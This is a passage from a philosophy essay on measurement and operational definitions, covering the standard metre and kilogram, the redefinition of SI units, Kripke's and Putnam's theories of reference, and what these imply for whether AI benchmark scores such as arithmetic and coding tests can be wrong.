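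Such knowledge is rough. It showed that the figure for silver was much too high, but Daniell could not have used it to find that silver melts at about 1,760 °F, or to decide whether the fault lay in the clay or in the conversion. A strict operationalist might insist that Wedgwood's original degrees were correct by definition and that only the conversion failed. But she would then struggle to explain why anyone wanted a conversion. People wanted one because they already thought that a kiln had more of the same property that makes boiling water hot.

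For arithmetic, the other uses include giving a model new sums or asking it to total a bill. Laying out 17 rows of 6 tiles and counting them gives 102, which supports A's answer over the key's. B's score of 40 on new sums conflicts with its perfect score on the leaked ones. A model that multiplies perfectly but cannot divide could not split a restaurant bill, so its score of 100 overstates its arithmetic ability. Chang's view therefore accounts for a wrong key, leaked questions and training for the test.

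This approach allows for measurement error by giving up Bridgman's 1927 formula. Arithmetic ability then means more than a test score, so the score can be inaccurate. Chang still considers the approach operational in a wider sense, because lighting a fire and melting a crucible are operations even though they aren't measurements.

The looser view also has problems. People can disagree about which uses count. If a model does sums well but misreads word problems, one person may blame its arithmetic and another its reading. A developer could also revise a provisional definition every time a favoured model did badly. Daniell's objection was convincing because his knowledge of silver did not depend on the clay. The reasons for revising a benchmark must likewise not depend on who gains from the revision.

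### Scores as indexes

*Intelligence Is What the Intelligence Test Measures. Seriously* (van der Maas, Kan and Borsboom, 2014) defends Boring's best-known sentence with a new argument. The argument starts from the fact that people who do well on one kind of intelligence test tend to do well on all the others. The classical explanation is a common cause, general intelligence or *g*, which raises all the scores. If *g* exists, the tests are instruments for detecting it. Psychologists could swap one suitable test for another without changing what they measure, add more tests to measure it more precisely, and rank tests by how well they measure it.

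The rival explanation, mutualism, is that abilities help one another to develop. A good memory helps a child learn words, and knowing more words makes things easier to remember. Scores on different tests would then correlate without a common cause. A total score would be only a weighted sum, like the Dow Jones Industrial Average, which summarises share prices but does not cause economic growth. Looking for a gene for *g* would therefore be hopeless.

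If intelligence is an index that sums test scores, changing the tests changes the index, and no single way of combining them is correct. People have to choose on practical grounds, so the best intelligence test is whichever best predicts success at school, at work or in society. Van der Maas and colleagues would even allow the number of books someone owns to count towards the total. They conclude that intelligence in this sense is whatever IQ tests measure, though they doubt that "measure" is the right word.

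The argument depends on mutualism being true, and the correlations between tests can't establish that, because a common cause would produce them too. But an operationalist can keep her definition whether or not mutualism is true, by declaring that her benchmark score is an index. She then accepts that no procedure could measure the quantity better, and says that this does no harm, because people can still prefer a more useful index.

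An operationalist can explain why one test is better than another for a given purpose. Suppose a firm wants a model to total its invoices, and model A will total more of them correctly than model B. The firm should then prefer an index with a corrected answer key that ranks A above B. A score that B earned by memorising the questions is a poor guide to how B will handle invoices. A test of multiplication alone may suit a firm that only needs multiplication.

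She still can't say that A's 95 was too low, only that it was less useful to this firm. A publisher checking which models had memorised its answer key would find the faulty key more useful than the corrected one. Stock indexes don't avoid the problem either. If a clerk enters a $102 share price as $112, that day's index is wrong, because the share had a price before anyone entered it. An index can be wrong whenever its components can be, so the operationalist again has to say whether each component of a score records a right answer or only a match with the key.

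In Zhu's study, a single index of AI benchmarks predicted scores on other benchmarks nearly as well as a more elaborate model. Zhu left out each of the four work benchmarks in turn and predicted its scores from the other eleven. With linear methods, a plain average of the eleven accounted for 77 percent of the variation, and a model with three separate factors accounted for 81 percent. With methods based on decision trees, which predicted less well overall, the average did slightly better than the three-factor model.

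But the average predicted scores on other benchmarks, and Zhu leaves open whether any of these scores predict professional work. To find out, someone would have to measure the work, perhaps by recording how many invoices a model totals correctly. If the record contained mistakes, the index that best predicted it might not be the one that best predicted correct invoices. An operationalist could treat the record as one more index and ask what it is useful for, but customers would still notice if the firm overcharged them.

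## The standard metre and the redefinition of units

For most of the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, laws and treaties defined units by particular objects. The metre was the length of a certain metal bar and the kilogram was the mass of a certain cylinder, so the argument that a defining procedure cannot be wrong applied almost literally to these units.

The French revolutionaries first defined the metre as one forty-millionth of the Earth's circumference through the poles. Müller (2023) recounts in *The weight of Wittgenstein's standard metre* that two expeditions surveyed the line from Dunkirk to Barcelona in the 1790s, and instrument makers made a platinum bar to the resulting length. Partly because the scientists misjudged how flattened the Earth is, the bar was about 0.2 millimetres too short. The law then redefined the metre as the length of the bar, which made the bar correct by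 definition without changing its length. Under the new definition, the Earth's circumference through the poles is about 40,008 kilometres instead of 40,000.

### Wittgenstein and Kripke on the bar

In section 50 of *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein wrote that the standard metre in Paris is the one thing that nobody can say is, or is not, one metre long. He added that saying this about the bar is "only to mark its peculiar role in the game of measuring", not to give it a remarkable property. He compared the bar to an imaginary sample of sepia, sealed away in Paris. If "sepia" means the colour of that sample, there is nothing to compare the sample with.

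Müller spells out the reasoning that philosophers usually find in this passage. If "this is x metres long" means "this is x times as long as that bar", then saying that the bar is one metre long amounts to saying that it is as long as itself, which reports no measurement. Müller thinks Wittgenstein used this claim only as an illustration, without endorsing it. Most commentators disagree, but the claim matters here whoever held it. On Wittgenstein's view as commonly understood, calling the bar "right" is as inappropriate as calling it "wrong", because nobody is measuring anything, whereas an operationalist might say that the bar is always exactly right.

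Saul Kripke replied in *Naming and Necessity* (1980) that the bar is a stick like any other. If someone can find that it is 39.37 inches long, he asked, why isn't it one metre long? He distinguished between definitions that give a term's meaning, so that the term and its definition are synonyms, and definitions that fix a term's reference by using a description to pick out what the term will stand for. Someone who says "one metre is the length of this bar now" uses the bar to pick out a certain length. From then on "one metre" stands for that length even in hypothetical cases, so if the bar had been hotter, it would have been longer than a metre.

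The person who fixes the unit therefore knows a priori, that is, without measuring, that the bar is one metre long at the moment of definition. Yet this could have been false, because someone might have heated the bar beforehand. It could not have been false if "one metre" had simply meant "the length of this bar, whatever that is".

If "metre" means the length of the standard bar, no damage to the bar can ever make it shorter than a metre. But if the bar only fixes which length the word refers to, it is guaranteed to be a metre long only at the moment the reference is fixed. Someone could drop and damage it the next day, and every ruler then checked against it would be wrong too.

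In *Who Is Afraid of Truth Gaps?*, Mácha defends Wittgenstein against this reply, though he regards both ways of fixing a reference as legitimate. He argues that when someone measures the bar in inches, the inch ruler is the standard and the bar is an ordinary object, and Wittgenstein never ruled out measuring it that way. Converting the result to metres requires a conversion rate. If the two units have separate standards, people can find that rate only by comparing the standards, so it is measured rather than known in advance. Kripke assumed a separate standard for inches, but the United States had defined its inch from the metre since 1893, at exactly 39.37 inches to the metre, so an American ruler could not have provided an independent check.

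Mácha also asks what happens after the metre is defined. On Kripke's account, the metre is an abstract length that the bar once had, but a surveyor cannot lay an abstract length along a field. She has only the bar. Kripke's distinction allows that the bar could have changed length without her knowing, but it gives her no way to find out.

### Checking the bar against its copies

By the time Wittgenstein wrote, the Paris bar was no longer the standard metre. Measuring with it required touching its ends, which wore it down. In 1889 an international conference replaced it with a platinum-iridium bar kept at Sèvres, just outside Paris, on which two fine scratches marked the metre at the temperature of melting ice. The makers produced a few dozen such bars, and most went to other countries as copies. According to Müller, later comparisons with the copies showed that the official bar had shrunk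 by 0.5 micrometres, or half a millionth of its length.

If a metre is defined as whatever length the standard bar has, the bar can never be longer or shorter than a metre. Müller imagines that the bar falls off a table and bends, which shortens it by 0.1 percent. Read literally, the definition would then imply that London and New York are further apart and that sound travels faster. A two-metre pipe in a hardware shop would now be more than two metres long, but it would still fit in the car because the car would have grown too. Lawmakers could add that the bar must be straight, but they would then need further clauses about wear and chemical change. Eventually they would need one saying that the bar must not have changed length, and nobody could check that if the bar were the only standard.

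Clifford asked whether everything in the solar system might be changing size together, which no measurement could detect. Comparing the bars, by contrast, does reveal a change, leaving only the question of which bar changed. Metrologists attributed the change to the official bar because otherwise dozens of bars in different countries would all have had to grow by about the same amount. Müller concludes that the special role philosophers gave to one bar belonged to the whole network of bars and the techniques for comparing them. This also answers Mácha's question, at least in practice, because the surveyor can tell whether her bar has changed by comparing it with others.

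Müller also doubts that anyone fixed the metre in the way Kripke describes. The bar presented at the ceremony of 22 June 1799 was unfinished, and its makers worked on it for another nine months. No one reports that they cooled it to 0 °C for the occasion. This is a fair correction to the history, but Kripke's distinction requires only that someone could define a unit this way.

### The kilogram that lost or gained

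A platinum-iridium cylinder about 39 millimetres high and wide defined the kilogram until 2019. Between 1988 and 1992, the International Bureau of Weights and Measures at Sèvres compared it with copies from around the world. Over the previous century the copies had become, on average, about 50 micrograms (5 parts in 100 million) heavier relative to the cylinder.

Officially, the copies of the International Prototype Kilogram had gained mass, because the prototype's mass was exactly one kilogram by definition. It seemed at least as likely that the prototype had lost some. A balance shows only the difference between two masses, so the weighings could not show which had changed. They also could not show whether the prototype and its copies had all gained or lost mass together, which was possible because they were made of the same alloy and had been kept in similar conditions for a century.

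Dirt was an easier problem. The cylinder slowly collected a film of dirt from the air, and in 1989 the committee that supervises the Bureau ruled that the kilogram was the cylinder's mass just after cleaning by a prescribed method. Technicians rubbed it with a chamois leather soaked in ether and alcohol, then washed it with steam. Under that ruling, a dirty cylinder weighed slightly more than a kilogram. An operationalist can accept this, since cleaning had become part of the procedure. But the copies still differed from the cylinder after the same cleaning.

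In 2014 the Bureau again took out the cylinder that defined the kilogram and found that the working standards it used for everyday calibrations had drifted by 35 micrograms. Some of the certificates it had issued in the preceding years were wrong, and comparison with the cylinder showed by how much. Defining a unit of mass by an object leaves room for error in measuring the mass of every object except that one.

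### The Earth as a clock

Until 1960 a second was 1/86,400 of an average solar day, so by definition the Earth's rotation could not run slow. Yet astronomers found that the Moon drifted irregularly from its predicted positions. In 1939 Harold Spencer Jones, Britain's Astronomer Royal, showed that the Sun and Mercury had similar irregularities, in proportion to how fast each body moves across the sky. A faulty clock would produce exactly this pattern, because when a clock loses a minute, every body appears ahead of its predicted position by the distance it travels in a minute. If the clock were not at fault, each body would have needed its own disturbance, and all the disturbances would have had to vary together.

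Astronomers concluded that the Earth's rotation was irregular. Days are getting longer by roughly 2 milliseconds a century, and their length also varies by a few milliseconds over decades. But Bridgman had pointed out that such reasoning is circular, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, because physicists use clocks to establish the laws of physics and trust a clock to tick regularly because of those laws. An operationalist could therefore say that astronomers chose a new meaning for "regular" that kept their laws simple, rather than discovering that the Earth's rotation was irregular.

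The atomic clocks of the 1950s make it harder, though not impossible, to maintain that "regular" is only a convenient choice made for astronomy. They depend on the behaviour of atoms rather than the motion of planets, yet they too showed the Earth's rotation to be irregular. If the choice were only one of convenience, there would be no reason to expect atoms to conform to it.

In 1967 the General Conference on Weights and Measures, the treaty body that decides on units, redefined the second as 9,192,631,770 periods of a certain radiation from the caesium atom. After that, the Earth's rotation was a quantity to measure like any other. Timekeepers have added 27 leap seconds since 1972 to keep clocks close to it. In October 2026 the conference voted to stop adding them, according to Euronews' *World time to drop the leap second from May 2027* (2026).

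The Bureau (BIPM) had published the proposal earlier in the year in *Projets de résolution* (2026). It would let clocks drift up to an hour from the Earth's rotation, which should take several centuries. In the same document, the BIPM complains about technology companies that avoid inserting a leap second by adjusting their clocks in other ways, so the time they distribute does not conform to the official unit. A company's seconds really are the wrong length during such an adjustment.

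### The 1990 temperature scale

Thermodynamic temperature is the quantity that appears in the laws of physics, such as the law relating the temperature of a thin gas to the speed of sound in it. Measuring it directly is slow and difficult, so laboratories use a substitute, the International Temperature Scale of 1990, which assigns exact numbers to the temperatures at which certain pure substances melt, freeze or boil. For most temperatures in between, it specifies a platinum resistance thermometer and a set of equations.

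On this scale silver freezes at exactly 1,234.93 kelvins, by definition. The committee chose that number to match the best estimates of silver's thermodynamic temperature, but physicists have since made better ones. Write T for the thermodynamic temperature and T₉₀ for the value on the 1990 scale. The published differences include:

- T − T₉₀ ≈ −0.004 kelvins where argon freezes, at about −189 °C
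- T − T₉₀ ≈ +0.004 kelvins where gallium melts, at about 30 °C
- T − T₉₀ ≈ +0.05 kelvins where silver freezes, at about 962 °C

So metrologists use an operational definition and publish a table of its errors. This is consistent because T₉₀ and T are different quantities. The figure for silver is exact as a value of T₉₀ but about 0.05 kelvins too low as an estimate of T. Most laboratories ignore the difference, and anyone who needs T can add the correction.

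The scale even allows one temperature to have two values, because some of its ranges overlap and T₉₀ has more than one definition where they do. Under the official text, these definitions have equal status, although very precise measurements may show a difference between them. The argument against operationalism relied on the assumption that properly following a defining procedure yields a single true value, but here two laboratories can both follow the rules perfectly and get different results. The committee accepted this because the differences are far too small to matter to most users.

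### Definition and realisation since 2019

On 20 May 2019 the kilogram cylinder lost its official role. The new system defines every unit by giving exact values to seven constants, as the metre had done since 1983 by means of the speed of light. For the kilogram the main one is the Planck constant, h, which relates the energy of light to its frequency:

h = 6.62607015 × 10⁻³⁴ kg m² s⁻¹

The Planck constant has the unit kg m² s⁻¹. The fixed values of the speed of light and the caesium frequency already define the metre and the second, so fixing the numerical value of the Planck constant defines the kilogram.

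Nobody can put the Planck constant on a balance, so laboratories also need a realisation, which is an object or experiment that puts the definition into practice. One is the Kibble balance. A current I through a coil in a magnetic field holds up a mass m against gravity, g. The experimenter then moves the coil through the same field at speed v and measures the voltage U that this produces. If B is the strength of the field and L the length of wire in the coil, then:

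- mg = BLI when the coil holds up the mass
- U = BLv when the coil moves
- so mgv = UI

B and L, which are hard to measure accurately, have cancelled out. Physicists can measure the voltage and current using quantum effects that depend on h, and this gives the mass in terms of h.

The other main method is to count the atoms in a nearly perfect sphere of silicon. Silicon atoms form a pattern of repeating cubes with eight atoms each, so a sphere of volume V contains 8V/a³ atoms, where a is the width of a cube. Multiplying this number by the mass of one atom, which other experiments have related to h, gives the mass of the sphere.

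Before 2019, physicists used Kibble balances to measure the Planck constant, h, using masses traced back to the metal cylinder that defined the kilogram. Now h has an exact value by definition, and they use it to measure masses, including the cylinder's. On the day of the change, the cylinder still had a mass of one kilogram as far as anyone could tell, but with an uncertainty of about 10 micrograms. The new definition made it possible for the cylinder's mass to differ from one kilogram, which the old definition had ruled out.

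The new realisations of the kilogram have differed from one another more than expected from their makers' estimates of uncertainty. For now, laboratories therefore use a consensus value drawn from repeated comparisons instead of each issuing their own kilogram. The first consensus value, introduced in February 2021, differed from the old cylinder by 2 micrograms, and the second, from March 2023, differed from it by 7 micrograms. Each had an uncertainty of about 20 micrograms.

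A strict operationalist would again have to accept two kinds of kilogram, one defined by the Kibble balance and one by silicon spheres, and call both correct. Because the definition is now separate from both methods, metrologists can say that when two results conflict, at least one is wrong, even if nobody yet knows which. The methods' reliance on different physics also helps, because a slight error in the theory behind the voltage measurements would affect every Kibble balance but not the silicon spheres.

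If the arithmetic benchmark is meant to count correct answers, its stored key is likewise only one realisation of that definition. If a second person works out all 100 answers without seeing the key, their answers are another realisation, and wherever the two sets differ, at least one answer is wrong.

### The next definition of the second

The second is defined by the frequency of an undisturbed caesium atom, which no laboratory has. Magnetic fields and the warmth of the surroundings shift the frequency of real atoms, so physicists estimate these shifts and correct for them. A caesium clock can therefore measure the second inaccurately, even though caesium defines it.

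Newer clocks use other atoms, with frequencies in the range of visible light. According to BIPM, the best of these optical clocks are up to 100 times more accurate than any realisation of the current definition of the second. This is possible even if no procedure can measure a quantity better than the one that defines it, because the new clocks are more accurate in the sense that they keep closer to the undisturbed frequency of their own atoms. While caesium defines the second, nobody can measure how many times an optical clock ticks in a second more accurately than a caesium clock allows.

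Physicists can compare two optical clocks directly and express the result as a ratio of their frequencies, without using seconds. The ratio between the undisturbed frequencies of two kinds of atom does not depend on the definition of the second. If two laboratories get different values for it, at least one has made an error that changing the definition would not remove. The BIPM reports noticeable inconsistencies among measured frequency ratios.

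These inconsistencies are one reason the caesium definition still stands in late 2026. The draft resolution for the October conference said that experts had not agreed on which atom to use, or whether to use one kind or several in combination. It called for a proposal to be ready for the next conference, in 2030.

### What a standard can be wrong about

As long as an object or constant defines a unit, nobody can discover that its official value is wrong. But people generally also expect a standard to stay the same, and the metre bar did not. They may also want it to match something else, as the metre was meant to match a fraction of the Earth's circumference and the 1990 temperature scale to match thermodynamic temperature.

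Since 2019 no experiment can show that the Planck constant, h, has a different value in official units, just as the cylinder that once defined the kilogram could not weigh 50 micrograms less than a kilogram. If constants of nature did change over time, physicists would notice it in pure numbers, such as the ratio between the frequencies of two kinds of atom. They would then have to decide which constant had changed, much as they once had to decide whether the cylinder or its copies had changed. The new system is safer because well-tested theories give physicists better reason to expect h to stay the same than they ever had for the cylinder's mass.

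An operationalist can accept all of this if she treats each redefinition as a change of concept. She can say that metrologists matched the new kilogram to the old one only to avoid the expense of adjusting every scale in the world. But she has to treat the shrinking of the metre bar as a mere inconvenience, although the metrologists who reported it thought they had discovered something about the bar.

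Metrologists could separate the definition of the kilogram from its realisations because physics already had an equation connecting mass to a constant. Nobody has such an equation for arithmetic ability, so a benchmark's developers can describe that ability only in words. A score can be wrong about the ability only if those words refer to something definite.

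## How a term can refer to a quantity that its first test measures badly

People talked about gold for thousands of years before anyone had heard of atomic numbers. They recognised it by its colour and weight, and sometimes they were fooled. According to the causal theory of reference, which Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam developed independently around 1970, speakers attach the word "gold" to certain samples, and it then refers to anything with the same underlying nature, even if nobody yet knows what that nature is. Something could therefore pass all their tests for gold without being gold. If words for quantities work in the same way, people can use a test to introduce a term for a quantity even if the test measures that quantity badly.

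### Samples and what they have in common

In *Naming and Necessity*, Kripke imagines a naming ceremony in which someone points to a collection of objects and says that gold is the substance that almost all of them are made of. He admits that the ceremony is artificial, since people may have discovered gold many times in different places. Later speakers learn the word from earlier ones, so someone who has never seen gold can still refer to it. The collection fixes the word's reference without giving its meaning, as the Paris bar did for "metre".

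Putnam explains the idea with water in *The Meaning of 'Meaning'* (1975). A speaker points to a glass and says "this is water". From then on, water is whatever is the same liquid as the stuff in the glass, and scientists may need a long time to find out what makes two liquids the same. If the glass turns out to contain gin, the speaker doesn't want the definition to stand. Putnam treats an operational definition the same way, as "simply a way of pointing out a standard". The procedure picks out the stuff that normally passes it. An unusual sample that passes but has a different structure from the rest isn't water.

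Putnam's Twin Earth thought experiment also contradicts Bridgman's claim that a concept is equivalent to a set of operations. On a distant planet, Twin Earth, the lakes contain a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical formula, which Putnam abbreviates as XYZ. In 1750 nobody on either planet knew enough chemistry to tell the liquids apart, and people on both used the same operations to identify "water". Putnam argues that the word nevertheless referred to H₂O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth.

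### Archimedes and the false gold

Putnam asks the reader to suppose that a piece of metal, X, would have passed every test for gold available to Archimedes, but that a modern laboratory could easily tell it from gold.

1. Greek speakers apply their word for gold to a great many pieces of metal, nearly all of which have the same structure.
2. They recognise new pieces by features such as colour and weight. X has these features, so Archimedes calls it gold.
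3. Someone melts X, and it separates into two metals, which the other pieces do not do. Archimedes can see this without any theory of atoms, and he begins to doubt that X is gold.
4. Chemists eventually discover that the ordinary pieces consist of the element with atomic number 79, and that X does not.
5. So X was not gold when Archimedes called it gold, and he was mistaken.

An operationalist would say instead that "gold" used to mean whatever passed the tests of the time. On this view, Archimedes was right to call X gold, and the word has since changed its meaning. Putnam replies that the tests have improved enormously but the word still refers to the same metal. Kripke agrees that finding out what gold is does not change the meaning of "gold", because the possibility of such discoveries was "part of the original enterprise".

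A test can also wrongly exclude things. Kripke imagines an optical illusion, caused by the air around gold mines, that has always made a blue metal look yellow. He thinks that if scientists discovered this, newspapers would report that gold is blue, not that there is no gold. So people could be wrong about a feature that every sample seemed to have.

In a footnote, Kripke says people know in advance that the samples are not typically fool's gold (iron pyrites), because gold is by definition what nearly all of them consist of. People therefore could not be wrong about all the samples. Some of the operationalist's certainty remains, but it applies to the samples as a group and not to any single result.

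Putnam argues that we can say Archimedes was wrong to call X gold, using the best theory available. A critic may think that modern chemistry has no more authority over an ancient Greek word than Archimedes' own beliefs did. Putnam advises this critic to stop asking whether old statements were true, and to say only that Archimedes was justified in calling X gold and that nobody would be today. He thinks this is better than keeping the notion of truth and pretending that "gold" has changed its meaning.

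Putnam argues that scientists talk as if later theories describe the same things better than earlier ones did, which is hard to understand if each theory is about something different. In an article on realism, Putnam (1975) reports the typical argument against positivists and operationalists, that they make the success of science a miracle. A determined operationalist can leave that success unexplained, but it is harder for her to ignore that X behaves differently from the other pieces of metal when melted, whichever theory she accepts.

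The account also depends on what speakers intend. Archimedes might have said that X had the right colour and weight and needed nothing more to count as gold. Putnam concedes that he cannot be certain about ancient Greek, though he has no doubt about modern English. He also accepts that some words are tied to a single criterion, as "hunter" means someone who hunts, and that people can stipulate such meanings for new terms. Bridgman's formula is more or less right about terms of this kind, such as "temperature on the 1990 scale" and "number of answers that match the key". But Putnam observes that words introduced in this way tend to acquire a further sense, in which they refer to an underlying nature. For example, a researcher who stipulates that "arithmetic ability" means a test score may later use the term to explain that score.

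### Temperature by touch

Kripke extends the theory from substances to phenomena that people can feel. People originally identified heat as whatever produces a certain sensation, and it turned out to be the motion of molecules. The sensation only fixes what the word "heat" refers to, since heat would have existed even if nobody had been able to feel it. In "Explanation and Reference" (1973), Putnam gave a similar account of physical magnitudes such as electric charge. Speakers can single out such a magnitude as the cause of certain effects long before they can describe it properly.

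On a cold morning, the metal arm of a park bench feels colder than the wooden seat because metal conducts heat away from the hand faster, although after a night outside both are at the same temperature. If "colder" meant "feels colder", the arm would be colder than the seat, and a thermometer that gave the same reading for both would be measuring something else. If "temperature" refers to the property that normally makes things feel hot or cold, touch gives the wrong result for the bench. The thermometer is more accurate, because how fast the metal conducts heat makes little difference to its final reading. The causal theory therefore allows what strict operationalism ruled out, both an error in the original test and a better test of the same quantity.

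Fixing what "temperature" refers to does not determine which numbers to assign to it. Kripke sets temperature aside in his lectures because of the question of how to fix its scale. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that an object at 60 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as one at 30, because the zero of the Celsius scale does not mark an absence of temperature. Two people can refer to the same property and agree about which of two kilns has more of it, yet disagree about how much more. Wedgwood's clay could have put his kilns in the right order even though the converted figures were wildly wrong.

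Physicists have also changed their theories of heat since the first thermometers, but they could still have been measuring the same quantity throughout. In *Realism and Reason*, Putnam thinks scientific terms can keep their reference through most changes of theory, though not necessarily all, because an earlier theory is very often a limiting case of a later one. This means that the later theory gives nearly the same results under restricted conditions.

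### One sample, many kinds

A gold ring is also a sample of metal, of solid matter and of things that people give at weddings. Pointing at it doesn't settle which of these kinds the speaker is naming. Philosophers call this the qua problem, from the Latin for "as", because the speaker has to point at the ring *as* gold and not as metal. If the Greek word had referred to metal in general, Archimedes would have been right to apply it to X, the false gold.

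Kripke discusses a related worry raised by Peter Geach. Pointing at Nixon could pick out a man or a nose, so Geach held that the namer has to supply a category, such as "man", which becomes part of the name's meaning. Kripke replies that the category may help to settle the reference even if it is wrong, as when people called Hesperus a star and it turned out to be a planet.

According to Putnam, speakers narrow the choice by supplying a category such as "liquid", and two liquids are the same if they agree in their important properties. He adds that which properties are important depends on people's interests. Usually people care most about what a thing is made of. In one context "water" means the pure chemical, and in another it means the stuff in Lake Michigan. If explorers found animals on Mars that looked just like tigers but had a chemistry based on silicon, Putnam would say that whether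 they were tigers depended on the context.

Choosing which kind of property matters does not decide which objects have it, so the operationalist does not win the argument by pointing out that people choose what their words mean. For example, Archimedes's interest in what a metal consists of does not determine what X consists of.

Kripke held that gold could not possibly have been anything but the element with atomic number 79, whereas Putnam later distanced himself from that kind of necessity. McDowell thinks Putnam was right to do so, because scientists don't classify things in the way Kripke's view requires. But in *Externalism without Essentialism*, he argues that this leaves Putnam without a single, general notion of "same substance" to guarantee that scientific terms keep their reference when theories change. That is a serious problem for a theory of all scientific language, but the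 possibility of measurement error requires only that a community has settled what it is trying to measure, and chemists and brewers can settle this differently.

The same problem arises for quantities. The feeling of cold depends on how fast heat leaves the hand as well as on the temperature of the bench. If "cold" names whatever causes the feeling, it might name the rate of heat loss, and then touch gave the right result for the metal arm after all. The other uses of the word count against this reading. People also use it to predict whether a puddle will freeze or milk will keep, and the temperature of the surroundings is a better guide to that than how a railing feels. Kripke notes that the original sample of a kind grows as people discover new instances. Similarly, each new use of a word rules out some of the things it might have referred to. If people use a word only to report scores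 on one test, it has few other uses that could narrow down what it refers to.

### Phlogiston and Newton's mass

Many eighteenth-century chemists believed that burning things give off a substance called phlogiston. No such substance exists, and burning normally takes up oxygen from the air. If chemists introduced the word for "the substance that escapes from burning things", it referred to nothing. If they had instead introduced it for "whatever is responsible for burning", it might have referred to oxygen, and they would have been wrong only about which way it moved. Hardly anyone wants to accept that result, so a causal theorist has to let a description, as well as the cause, help determine what a word refers to, and has to say how badly the description can fit before the word fails to refer. Putnam advised giving earlier scientists the benefit of the doubt wherever that is reasonable,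 which leaves a good deal to judgment.

Kripke has an example in which reference fails even though everything in the sample belongs to one kind. Scientists find some objects that seem to lack at least one feature of each known kind, and they announce a new kind, K. But they observed the objects badly, and the objects belong to a kind that was already known. Kripke says that K then does not exist, which means that a better instrument could not detect it either.

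Hartry Field raised a subtler problem in "Theory Change and the Indeterminacy of Reference" (1973). Newton believed that a body's momentum is its mass times its velocity, and also that its mass does not depend on how fast it is moving. In special relativity no single quantity satisfies both. One candidate is rest mass, m, which is the same at every speed. The other is relativistic mass, which gives the right momentum when multiplied by velocity:

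relativistic mass = m / √(1 − v²/c²)

Here v is the body's speed and c is the speed of light. Field argued that nothing in Newton's work settles which of the two he meant, so his word "mass" partially referred to each. On this account, a sentence containing the word is true if it is true on both readings, false if it is false on both, and otherwise neither. Physicists today mostly use "mass" for rest mass, but that doesn't show that Newton did.

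Partial reference has little effect on ordinary measurement. At 30 kilometres per second, roughly the speed of the Earth around the Sun, the two quantities differ by about 5 parts in a billion. For a one-kilogram weight that is 5 micrograms, a tenth of the discrepancy that troubled the keepers of the old metal kilogram. A kitchen scale that reads 20 grams too high is wrong for both quantities. Whether a discrepancy is an error becomes unclear only when it is smaller than the difference between the two quantities.

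### What "intelligence" and "coding ability" might name

On the causal theory, testers need not define an ability before they measure it. The psychologist Arthur Jensen wrote in 1969 that intelligence, like electricity, is easier to measure than to define, and the history of electricity suggests the claim is not absurd. If people who do well on intelligence tests share some underlying nature, "intelligence" could refer to it even though nobody can yet describe it. Boring's tests would then be a first attempt to measure it, and psychologists could correct them.

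The defence works only if there is something for the word to refer to. "IQ, Heritability and Inequality" (1974), by the philosophers Ned Block and Gerald Dworkin, rejects settling this by definition and treats the source of differences in IQ scores as an open question. Testers pointed out that people with high scores tend to do well at school and at work. Block and Dworkin thought this was weak evidence that the tests measure intelligence, since motivation, persistence and family background can also help people do well at both. In terms of Kripke's ceremony, the testers had pointed to a group of high scorers and assumed that one thing made nearly all of them score highly, but different members might have scored highly for different reasons. Testers therefore need evidence about causes that the scores alone cannot provide, though this does not prove that intelligence is unreal, or even that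 the tests fail to measure it.

More recent writers doubt that psychological attributes are enough like physical ones for terms to refer to them in the same way. Maul, Torres Irribarra and Wilson (2016), in *On the philosophical foundations of psychological measurement*, think psychological attributes are far less likely to be part of a network of causal laws, because they depend on particular cultures and periods. One of their examples is "college readiness". If colleges changed what they taught, different students would be ready for them, even if the students themselves had not changed. By contrast, Putnam (1970), in *Is Semantics Possible*, described natural kinds as classes whose familiar features are "held together" by deeper mechanisms.

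Yet Putnam accepted that some useful words do not name a kind with a shared hidden structure. The word "jade" covers two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, with quite different compositions but similar textures. Some diseases have turned out to be only clusters of symptoms, without a single underlying cause like that of tuberculosis. When there is no hidden structure, he says, superficial features determine what the word applies to.

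"Coding ability" could turn out in any of these ways. Suppose two models get the same score on a test of familiar bugs, but one finds bugs by tracing what a program does at each step, and the other by recognising mistakes that resemble ones in its training data. If most models trace programs, the second model is something like fool's gold. If models are evenly divided between the two methods, coding ability is more like jade. The high correlations that Zhu found between benchmarks don't show which of these is right.

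If "arithmetic ability" means whatever nearly all the high-scoring models on the arithmetic benchmark have in common, what it refers to depends on which models are in the sample. If nearly all the high scorers work out the answers, the term refers to that, and model B, which memorised the key, lacks the ability despite its perfect score. But if most of them had memorised the key, the term would refer to whatever memorisers share, and model A, the only one that could do the sums, would not have "arithmetic ability" in this sense.

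If "coding ability" does not refer to a single underlying property, evaluators cannot say that a benchmark fails to measure the real ability, or that a rival benchmark measures it better. But they can still be wrong about how well a model does particular tasks. For example, a model has a definite success rate at repairing programs it has never seen, whatever goes on inside the model, and a test with leaked questions can overstate that rate.

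Some general comparisons also still hold if evaluators use Field's rule. Suppose coding consists only of fixing bugs and writing new functions, and three models attempt 100 tasks of each type. The counts below are accurate.

| | Bugs fixed | Functions written correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Model C | 60 | 70 |
| Model D | 50 | 65 |
| Model E | 40 | 90 |

C is a better coder than D however much weight each task gets, so a benchmark that ranks D above C is wrong. Whether C is better than E depends on how much fixing bugs matters relative to writing functions. If the two tasks count equally, C and E tie at 130. If fixing a bug counts twice as much as writing a function, C wins by 190 to 170, and if writing a function counts twice as much, E wins by 220 to 200. A benchmark that reports only the total has a choice of weights built in, and if there is no single ability for the total to measure, no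 further testing could show that those weights are wrong.

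## How thermometers improved and why intelligence tests may not have

Thermometers measure temperature better than touch does, but the people who first concluded this had no trusted instrument to check either against. In an interview on The HPS Podcast, *Hasok Chang on 'Epistemic Iteration'* (2023), Chang describes the same problem for mercury. To find out whether mercury expands evenly as it warms, someone would have to plot its volume against the real temperature, which requires a thermometer they already trust. A good theory of heat could also settle the question, but physicists needed trustworthy thermometers to develop one. Chang's book *Inventing Temperature* (2004) traces how they made progress anyway.

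### From touch to thermoscopes

A thermoscope is a glass tube with no numbers on it, containing liquid that rises in warmth and falls in cold. People first trusted thermoscopes because they matched how warm things felt. Later, when the two disagreed, people usually trusted the thermoscope over their own sensations.

Chang uses an old experiment to explain why we trust a thermoscope over our sense of hot and cold. Someone puts one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then moves both to a bucket of lukewarm water, which feels cold to the first hand and warm to the second. If the water has a single temperature, the two sensations can't both be right, but a thermoscope gives one reading.

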